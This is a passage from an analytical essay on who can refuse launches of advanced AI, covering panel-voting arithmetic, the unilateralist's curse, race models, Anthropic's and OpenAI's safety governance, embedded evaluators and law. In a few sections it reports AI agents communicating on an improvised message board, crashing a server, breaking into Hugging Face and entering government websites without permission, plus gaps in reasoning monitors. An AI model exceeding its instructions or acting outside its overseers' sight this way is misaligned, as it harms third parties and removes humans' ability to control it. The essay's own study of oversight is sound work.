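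He explicitly counts only the interests of people alive today. Anyone who also cares about people who could live later should accept much longer delays for the same reduction in risk. The model behind the 97 percent figure only adds up expected years of life, so it also has the odd consequence that killing 97 percent of people for certain would be justified if the rest then lived 1,400 years. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent.

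The model also makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it would be. To get an average of 40 remaining years, it assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, which would be 200 million out of eight billion. The real number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day, because people die mostly when they are old and much of the world is young.

This comparison assumes that a safe system would have prevented every death during the delay, which favors early launch, and that an unsafe one would kill everybody. If a refusal lasts a year, requiring unanimity instead of a majority adds 0.384 × 62 million, or about 24 million, expected deaths for each safe system that developers submit, and prevents 0.027 × 8 billion, or 216 million, for each unsafe one. Unanimity therefore saves lives overall if more than about one in ten submitted systems is unsafe. If a refusal lasts only a month,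 that threshold falls to about one in a hundred.

A strict panel is much easier to defend if a developer can come back soon with better evidence. But each repeated request is also another chance to approve an unsafe system by mistake. A lone decider who considers the same unsafe system ten times, with an independent 10 percent chance of error each time, has a 0.651 probability of approving it at least once, the same as if ten separate launchers each considered it once. A unanimous panel is less prone to this error. After three hearings it would have approved a safe system 88 percent of the time and an unsafe one only 0.3 percent of the time. These figures assume that each hearing is a fresh judgement, but a reviewer who misread the test results in January will probably misread them again in March.

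### Mistakes that everyone shares

The same doubt applies to different people at a single hearing. Suppose half of each member's 10 percent error rate comes from a mistake that all of them share, such as trusting a test that doesn't work. Then all three are wrong together 5 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, each errs independently about 5.3 percent of the time, and all three almost never err at once. A panel that requires unanimity therefore approves an unsafe system about 5 percent of the time instead of 0.1 percent, and a panel that decides by majority does so 5.8 percent of the time. Adding a hundred more members who share the same mistake would not bring either figure below 5 percent.

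Under these assumptions, requiring unanimity is hardly safer than requiring a majority, and it still rejects far more safe systems. Two reviewers whose errors are independent would both be wrong only 1 percent of the time, a lower rate than any number of reviewers who share the blind spot could reach. Where the members get their evidence therefore matters more than how many there are. Three people who read the same summary from the developer are little better than one, but a member who can run new tests adds a lot.

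AI could make this worse as reviewers come to rely on it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI agents built on a small number of similar models will tend to share failure modes, security weaknesses and biases. Anthropic already uses automated systems to check most of what its research agents do. If every member of a panel used the same model to read the transcripts, the members could look independent and still all miss the same problem.

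Shared mistakes make a panel less protective, but they lower the risk when each party can launch on its own. If the ten free parties share half of their errors in the same way, the chance that at least one launches drops from 0.651 to 0.447, because more of their mistakes happen together and one launch is enough to do the harm. Calculations that assume independence therefore tend to overstate both the protection from a panel and the danger of many parties having the system.

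### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named the problem of independent launchers. When each member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, so the group acts too often. This can happen even if nobody is selfish and the members' estimates are right on average. The paper compares the problem to an auction in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins and pays too much.

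One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits and hadn't, but one person's misjudgment was enough for rabbits to become the country's most reviled pest.

In this model, *p* depends on the action's true value and the size of people's errors in estimating it. Each person estimates the value with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each person wrongly acts about 16 percent of the time, and with four people the chance that somebody acts is about half. If the true value is −3, each person acts only about 0.1 percent of the time, and with ten people the chance that somebody acts is still only about 1 percent. So the curse is strong when informed people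 disagree about an action and weak when the action is obviously terrible. Launching a self-improving AI could be terrible without being obviously so, in which case the curse would be strong and the harm severe.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that a veto creates the same problem in reverse. When any member can block an action, the most pessimistic one decides. The unanimous panel's 49 percent chance of rejecting a safe system comes from the same formula, 1 − (1 − 0.2)³, applied to members who can each block a launch rather than members who can each start one.

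They propose three ways for people in this position to make themselves less likely to act alone. The simplest is to share evidence and reasoning before acting, but this may not produce agreement, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous.

People can also correct for the curse without communicating, though they need some idea of how many others could launch. Your decision to launch only makes a difference if everyone else who could launch has decided not to, and this is evidence that you are too optimistic. In one version of the model, the only person able to launch should do so whenever they estimate the value of launching to be above zero. With two people able to launch, each should require an estimate of 0.54, and with four, each should require 1.

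The last way is for each party to keep its own opinion but let someone else decide. People could follow existing laws or hold a majority vote. Even a rule that only the tallest person may decide would remove the bias towards action. In the worked example, that rule would lower the risk from ten parties from 0.651 to 0.10. A majority vote among the ten would lower it to about 0.00015 if their errors were independent and they all obeyed the result. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the safety concerns. The pause held until they agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975.

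A vote only among those who can launch may still lean towards launching. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people can't take an action because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed the means. This selection effect makes directors of AI projects likely to be optimists, which is a reason to include people from outside the companies in the vote.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the curse depends on individuals reasoning badly, though people often describe it as a general failure of groups. The post accepts the mathematics but stresses that the people in the model act on their own estimates without allowing for what everyone else's restraint implies. This is a fair correction, and Bostrom and colleagues discuss the same point, but they doubt that real people can do the required calculation. A director competing with other companies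 also has a reason not to try, because somebody less cautious may take the profit if the director holds back.

Another objection is that acting alone has usually turned out well. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites an admission by Bostrom and colleagues that their principle might not have done well in the past. Dissidents and inventors often did valuable things that most of their contemporaries opposed. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, though most people with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have made such acts too rare in the past.

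The historical record is good evidence for letting people try things when a failure is limited and others can learn from it. It is much weaker evidence about an action that could kill everyone, since no such failure could appear in the record. Ellsberg's case also supports a right to warn the public, which is narrower than a right to launch. A company could let any employee warn the public about a system without letting any employee start it.

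### When rivals make each other less careful

So far, each party's chance of error has not depended on how many others there are. In a race, more rivals can also make each party accept more risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

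A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. The "enmity" *e* is 0 if teams don't care who wins, and 1 if losing is as bad as a disaster. The higher μ is, the more winning the race depends on ability rather than on cutting corners.

Suppose first that teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and in those cases the cut only adds ε to the chance of a disaster. The team stops cutting when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at s = μ/(en), or stays at full safety if that is more than 1. Doubling the number of teams therefore halves the level of safety, unless μ/(en) was above 1 to begin with.

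If teams know their own capabilities, the weaker ones cut corners to make up for it. If they know everyone's, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead over the second team allows, so a close race is very dangerous. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
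| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more information both raise the risk here, but not everywhere in the model. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, more teams can make the race safer. At μ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. When enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67 percent instead of 78, though it is still lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own.

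The finding about information depends heavily on how the winner is determined in the model. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that is ahead by any amount is certain to win. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, better performance only raises the chance of winning. Rivals then compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners if they learn that they are close. Making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only if a small lead almost settles the race. *Racing to the Precipice* also treats the winner as the only source of danger, but the break-in at Hugging Face shows that a system can do harm before anyone has won.

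*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy. It models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Both firms risk losing all future profit whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of what is safe. If firms can hide their progress for a while, one can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes it harder for them to keep to a safe pace. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what a rival does later. AI companies make these choices repeatedly, so the newer model is more realistic on this point.

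Theorists also disagree about whether the risk of a shared catastrophe makes anyone more careful. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice between waiting and launching, because it appears in the same way in every player's payoff and cancels out. It matters a lot in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms race when the danger is low, settle on a safe pace when it is high, and may do either in between. The difference is whether holding back reduces a firm's own chance of disaster, which it does if the firm is ahead and its rival would also slow down, but not if the rival will launch the same dangerous system anyway.

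In most of these models, more competitors make things worse. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing an industry's resources among more firms leads them to favor speed over safety. Above a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

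In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) puts the chance of catastrophe at 53 percent with two competing labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. The 75 percent is an assumption taken from another group's scenario, so the increase is more informative than the exact percentages. Each lab gains from being early but counts only its own share of the danger, and that share shrinks as more labs join.

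A party that can launch won't always do so immediately. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a country that is behind often waits until it catches up to use a risky technology, if the rivalry is only moderate or the country is not very capable. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may even wait too long to learn from a rival's experience. It also finds that firms are more likely to rush when their technologies are similar, which matters for published systems because everyone who builds on one starts with the same technology.

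What a panel on one developer achieves depends partly on how the others react. UChicago Harris reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that convincingly commits to going slower leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, competitors may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what each lab already has to lose. In the worked example, a panel on one developer with nine others free cut the risk only from 0.651 to 0.613. If the nine also became more careful in response and halved their error rate to 0.05, the risk would fall to 0.37. If they rushed to take advantage and their error rate rose to 0.15, the risk would rise to 0.77, higher than with no panel.

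## Who holds the decision inside AI companies now

A second decision-maker helps most when that person can refuse a launch and has evidence that doesn't come from the director. Anthropic and OpenAI both have written rules that let someone other than the chief executive refuse a launch. At Anthropic, the board and a separate trust must agree to a launch, but only when management defends it in a particular way. At OpenAI, a committee of four board members can halt any release, though they work part-time and the public knows little about what they review. Neither arrangement clearly gives anyone outside management a say over when staff start using a new model to build the next one.

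### Anthropic's policy before February 2026

Anthropic's rules are in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the original idea as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain threshold of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. Since May 2025, it has applied the third level, ASL-3, to its more capable models. ASL-3 includes automated filters that block dangerous questions and answers.

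The policy also contained what most readers took to be a promise to stop. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic reached the next level of ability without the matching safeguards. A footnote weakened this commitment. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor heading recklessly towards global catastrophe. The second allowed it to do so if any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, provided Anthropic also pressed the US government to act.

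Under those versions, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the policy, decided whether a launch could go ahead. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of Anthropic's directors and have no financial stake in the company. Neither the board nor the Trust had to approve the decision. Requiring two people to agree is better than relying on one, but both belonged to the company's leadership and depended on the same staff for evidence.

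The thresholds turned out to be hard to apply. Once Anthropic's models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

Anthropic's policy also had a threshold for AI research, which a model would reach if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic (2026) decided on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. If the model had reached the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own.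 Two weeks later the company replaced the whole policy and dropped this threshold.

### Version 3.0 and the approval of marginal risk

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the danger depends on what every leading developer does. It argued that if it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the familiar claim that restricting one developer changes little. It may well be right, as the arithmetic for one panel among ten free parties suggests, but Anthropic was the developer being restricted and had a commercial interest in believing it.

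Another reason was that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive to find that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Version 3.0 therefore divides the old commitments in two. Anthropic will keep some safeguards whatever its competitors do, including its existing ASL-3 protections. The most demanding ones, such as security strong enough to stop a government from stealing the weights, are now only recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises or implies that it will pause if it can't keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.1, from April 2026, adds that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

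Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report covers all its publicly available models, and internal models that Anthropic thinks pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. Each report estimates the overall risk and explains why the company decided to proceed. It also estimates the marginal risk, which is the risk Anthropic's models add to the risk other developers' systems already pose. If the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, both the board and the Trust must approve the report.

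For the first time, people outside Anthropic's management can refuse to approve a launch, but management largely determines whether they get the chance. Suppose the staff think a model carries a two percent risk of catastrophe. If management argues in the report that competitors' models are already just as dangerous, the board and the Trust have to approve the launch. If it argues that safeguards bring the risk down to an acceptable level, the rule doesn't require their approval. A management team that wants to avoid this check therefore has a reason to choose the more optimistic argument over the more candid one.

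Approving a report is also not quite the same as approving a launch, because Anthropic can finish several models within one reporting period, as it did between July and October. May's Version 3.3 refined how the company updates its assessment of an individual model between reports, but Anthropic still decides whether an internal model is risky enough to include.

For self-improvement, the most important change is probably to the threshold for automated research. A model now meets it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Version 3.1 explains that this means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. The doubling that METR estimated in November seems to put Anthropic close to this threshold, though the two measures have different baselines and METR didn't attribute all of the speed-up to AI.

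Crossing the threshold would require little of Anthropic. Williams and Freund report that the company commits at that point to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects that it describes as "no hard commitments". One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. This would help anyone trying to supervise 30,000 research agents. But nobody has to approve anything when the threshold is crossed, and making the argument that catastrophe hasn't become much more likely is now only a recommendation to the industry.

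### What critics and the Trust can do about it

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0. They thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. An actual pause would have shown the world that the company thought the danger was serious, and might have prompted governments to act. A report that finds the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would get much less attention. They also worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. They counted 11 that had adopted similar frameworks, and Anthropic lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the early adopters.

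They became more positive after studying the details. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, kept it and used the footnote to avoid it, or dropped it openly. They prefer that Anthropic dropped it openly, because a company that relies on an escape clause has an incentive to argue that its models add little risk even when they add a lot. They also approve of Anthropic's reporting on its internal models, which no other leading company did in a structured way, and of its promise to match a competitor's better safeguards when the cost is comparable. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

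Their argument for honesty is a good reason not to keep a pause commitment that the company wouldn't honour, but it doesn't explain why so few launches should need the board's approval. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require the board's sign-off before it deploys any model above a certain level of capability. The collective action problem makes it hard for a company to stop alone, but Anthropic could adopt this requirement with little difficulty even if its competitors didn't.

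Their other main complaint is that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", because it sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out everything a model could do. Volunteering this suggests that it wasn't trying to hide its lapses. But the same people found the lapses, judged their effect on safety to be minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Since then, an outside party has reviewed each year whether Anthropic follows its main procedures, which is a narrower question than whether a launch is safe.

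Version 3.0 required outside review of a Risk Report only if Anthropic had heavily redacted the report and it covered a model that could automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top research teams in fields that could upset the global balance of power. Version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, authorized the Trust to request a review itself and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. It also required Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly.

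Letting trustees call in an independent reviewer was a larger improvement than it looks, because it gives them evidence that management didn't choose and so makes them less likely to share management's mistakes. The Trust still can't stop a launch because of the reviewer's findings, unless the decision rests on marginal risk. It could use its say over who sits on the board, but that is slow and drastic in the same way as OpenAI's dismissal of Altman.

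### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

At OpenAI, more groups are involved in a launch. Staff test the model, and the Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees from different departments, uses the results to assess the risk and the safeguards. It then makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide (OpenAI, 2025). The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees major releases and can delay one until it is satisfied.

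According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it moves to external deployment. OpenAI employees run the review before internal deployment. The Safety Advisory Group may take part in both reviews, and the board committee has oversight.

It is less clear who prepares the evidence. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

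The committee's powers are unusual because OpenAI can't quietly remove them. In October 2025 the company restructured so that it could raise money more easily. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as shareholders, under the control of the original nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states, so OpenAI needed them not to object. In return, OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with several terms about safety:

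- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- On these matters the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see what it sees.
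- OpenAI must tell the Attorney General in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

These terms address two of the worries about a sole decider. A director who profits from a launch can't lawfully count that profit when judging its safety. The committee doesn't have to show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it can act on a doubt that nobody anticipated when writing the rules. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives Anthropic's board and Trust no equivalent general power.

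OpenAI's committee has used its power to delay models. Its chair, Zico Kolter, directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. When a reporter asked in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, he declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. In May 2026 he had to answer under oath, during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes his testimony that the committee twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody at the company had pushed back.

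This is much better than in 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI's directors couldn't be sure whether a review had taken place. But Kolter didn't name the models, and the public doesn't know how long the delays lasted or what changed during them. The lack of resistance might mean that OpenAI's leaders respect the committee, or that it has only asked for delays they could easily accept.

Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring, had reason to look for faults, but it also credits OpenAI where the company has complied. It points out that the committee consists entirely of part-time board members, and it found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help oversee the company. If that is right, the committee depends on OpenAI's staff both for the test results and for knowing which questions to ask. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran US Cyber Command, is a member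 and could presumably judge a security failure better than most directors, but he would first have to learn of it.

The committee isn't very separate from the company either. Altman left it in 2024, but in September 2026 Kolter was still the only member of the nonprofit's board who didn't also sit on the company's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that OpenAI must have at least two such directors within one year of the restructuring. With about a month left, OpenAI had appointed two new directors, but they sit on both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

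### Decisions that never reached the committee

The July break-in at Hugging Face was a hard test for this system because it happened before any decision about a release. OpenAI's staff made several decisions along the way that mattered more than most product releases.

According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's AI agents had been communicating on an improvised internal message board since 12 May. A team noticed this but didn't understand its significance. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to the security tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The automated monitors that read the models' reasoning weren't running on those tests.

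Whoever gave the advice on 27 June was in effect making a launch decision, though they probably didn't think of it as one. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the board committee about the earlier failures. The committee has a formal right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, which could include a decision to resume testing. But the contract defining that right isn't public, and the only power the memorandum spells out concerns halting releases. After the break-in, OpenAI assigned the committee to oversee the company's investigation.

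In August OpenAI introduced new monitoring of training runs and tests in which models can use tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the staff on duty have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of justification from June, when somebody had to find a reason to stop the tests. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of whatever it covers. A rule like this probably protects more people from errors that unfold over a weekend than a committee of directors does, since no board can meet that fast.

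OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's policy, dates from April 2025 and is out of date. Not For Private Gain notes that the framework omits the committee's power to stop a deployment, and that OpenAI had promised to add safeguards for models with "critical" abilities before any model reached that level. In August OpenAI concluded that Astra, then its next major model, might have critical cyberattack abilities. By September it had classified Astra as critical but had not updated the framework, and was working out the safeguards as it went along.

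Companies also promise more than a court could hold them to. OpenAI's fuller promises about internal deployment are in its Preparedness Framework, which has less legal force than the separate framework it published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law. Breaking that second framework can bring penalties under California's law, but it largely concerns models deployed to outsiders. thezvi observes that Anthropic likewise wrote one framework for the California law and another that it treats as the real one.

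| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the evidence | Staff, who write a Risk Report every three to six months | Staff, who test each model |
| Who reviews or recommends | The Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance; the Trust can request outside review | The Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leaders |
| Who decides | Management | Management |
| Who can refuse | The board and the Trust, if the case rests partly on marginal risk | The Safety and Security Committee, for any release |
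| Has anyone used that power? | No public record | Yes, two formal requests for delay by May 2026 |
| Internal deployment | Risk Reports cover internal models that Anthropic thinks add significant risk | Staff must carry out a safety review first; the committee's role is unclear |

### Evaluators with desks but no vote

Boards and trusts could rely less on management if independent people worked inside the company. Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he proposed this in September and committed Anthropic to it regardless of what other companies did. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR nearly the same access as an employee. It compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks.

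Under the October terms, METR's staff can look at internal material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in mid-November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

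None of these evaluators can stop a launch. Unlike bank examiners, who work for a regulator that can order a bank to change what it is doing, embedded evaluators are there because the company invited them. They can warn the public, which may embarrass a company into waiting, but the warning can come too late if the company starts using the AI internally the day training ends.

thezvi called the commitment excellent but thinks that neither company is giving evaluators the full access it promised, because even a company that means well has trade secrets to protect. Redactions can also remove a great deal, as they did from METR's November assessment. The evaluators had still seen the missing evidence, so their conclusion remains worth something, but outsiders have to take it on trust.

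METR's earlier review shows what an independent reader can add. On 20 October 2026, it assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

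So METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found its reasons much less convincing. This matters to whoever has to approve the next model. If the models are safe because they are limited, the case for safety weakens with each more capable model, and the previous report is a poor guide to whether to launch the next one. A director who read only the conclusion would miss this. The public probably could not have discovered the weakness in the monitoring, because the evidence for it was in the part that Anthropic withheld.

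The method will work less well at some other companies. thezvi finds the risk reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google revealing, often in ways that embarrass the company, but doubts that anyone could write a reporting requirement that Meta or xAI couldn't easily game if they wanted to. A company that doesn't want to learn from a report can fill in every section and still tell the reader very little.

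### Delays that companies imposed on themselves

In the second half of 2026, both companies voluntarily held back models or training runs. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", as The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports. The company restarted the large run ten days later.

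In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. The following week it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes that decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI was worried about what it might do without authorisation. If the researchers' objections were decisive, people with no formal veto stopped a release. This suggests that a company's internal culture can partly substitute for an approval rule, although OpenAI's leaders could have overruled the researchers.

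Anthropic's delay concerned an earlier decision, whether to start training. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic, which had planned to begin pretraining its next model that month, would hold off until January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said the delay would let Anthropic better protect its weights and improve alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted it. If the company isn't satisfied in January, it will wait longer, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

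Anthropic also reassigned staff, which suggests the delay was more than cosmetic. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than a hundred others. It had also begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, while smaller research projects continued.

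Alongside the delay, Anthropic is trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, staff may not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. They may use it for safety and security research once the company has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. This is the first rule at either company aimed directly at the point when one model is first used to help build the next. It gives human researchers time to study the new model before its work goes into its successor. But capabilities research can continue with the previous model, so the company gives up only the new model's advantage over the old one for those two weeks.

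Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that outsiders can't check any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and outsiders may not see training begin. Anthropic decides when its security is good enough and where safety research ends and capabilities research begins, though the two can be hard to separate when better tools help with both. Tech Trenches accepts that the delay is probably real. Anthropic had told investors in its October prospectus that it had put off a training run for more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

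The timing also makes it hard to tell how much the delay hurt Anthropic. The company had been on the stock market for 11 days, and its shares rose almost 16 percent on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so investors may not have been rewarding caution. An earlier delay seems to have hurt the company more. Amodei has written that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

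These cases are good evidence that a chief executive can choose to wait, even under heavy competition, but not that anyone else could have made him wait. Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". thezvi finds no explanation of why he believes this or how he would find out if he was wrong. The promise depends on the judgement of the same people who decided to build the system. Under Anthropic's current policy, they could also end the delay or drop the 14-day rule without asking the board or the Trust.

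## Giving governments or international bodies the power to block a launch

Unlike a company policy, a law can bind every developer in a country and give the power to refuse a launch to someone the company didn't choose. As of December 2026, though, American laws written for AI mostly require developers to disclose what they are doing. The European Union can order a model off its market. The US government did something similar in June 2026, using export controls that Congress had not designed for that purpose.

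### What the law requires now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, written while the law was still a bill, also lists duties to report security incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, including violations of the company's own framework, but it can't order the company to hold a model back.

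New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes both laws, along with Illinois's SB 315, as transparency legislation. Anthropic supported all three, and in June 2026 Amodei, its chief executive, argued that it was time for binding rules.

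The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and it requires the developer to test the model, reduce the risk and report serious incidents. Under Article 93, the European Commission may also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The article calls this a "request", but a company that ignores it can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

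This power can stop a model, and its standard is looser than those in the main American bills. But it applies only to what a company puts on the European market, so a developer in California could keep a model out of Europe and still use it to build the next one.

In the United States, a Commerce Department order has already led to the shutdown of public access to two models. On 12 June, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic blocked everyone to make sure it complied. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), Amazon and other companies had warned the department that users could get around the models' safeguards. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic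 examined a demonstration and found only minor weaknesses of a kind also present in other available systems.

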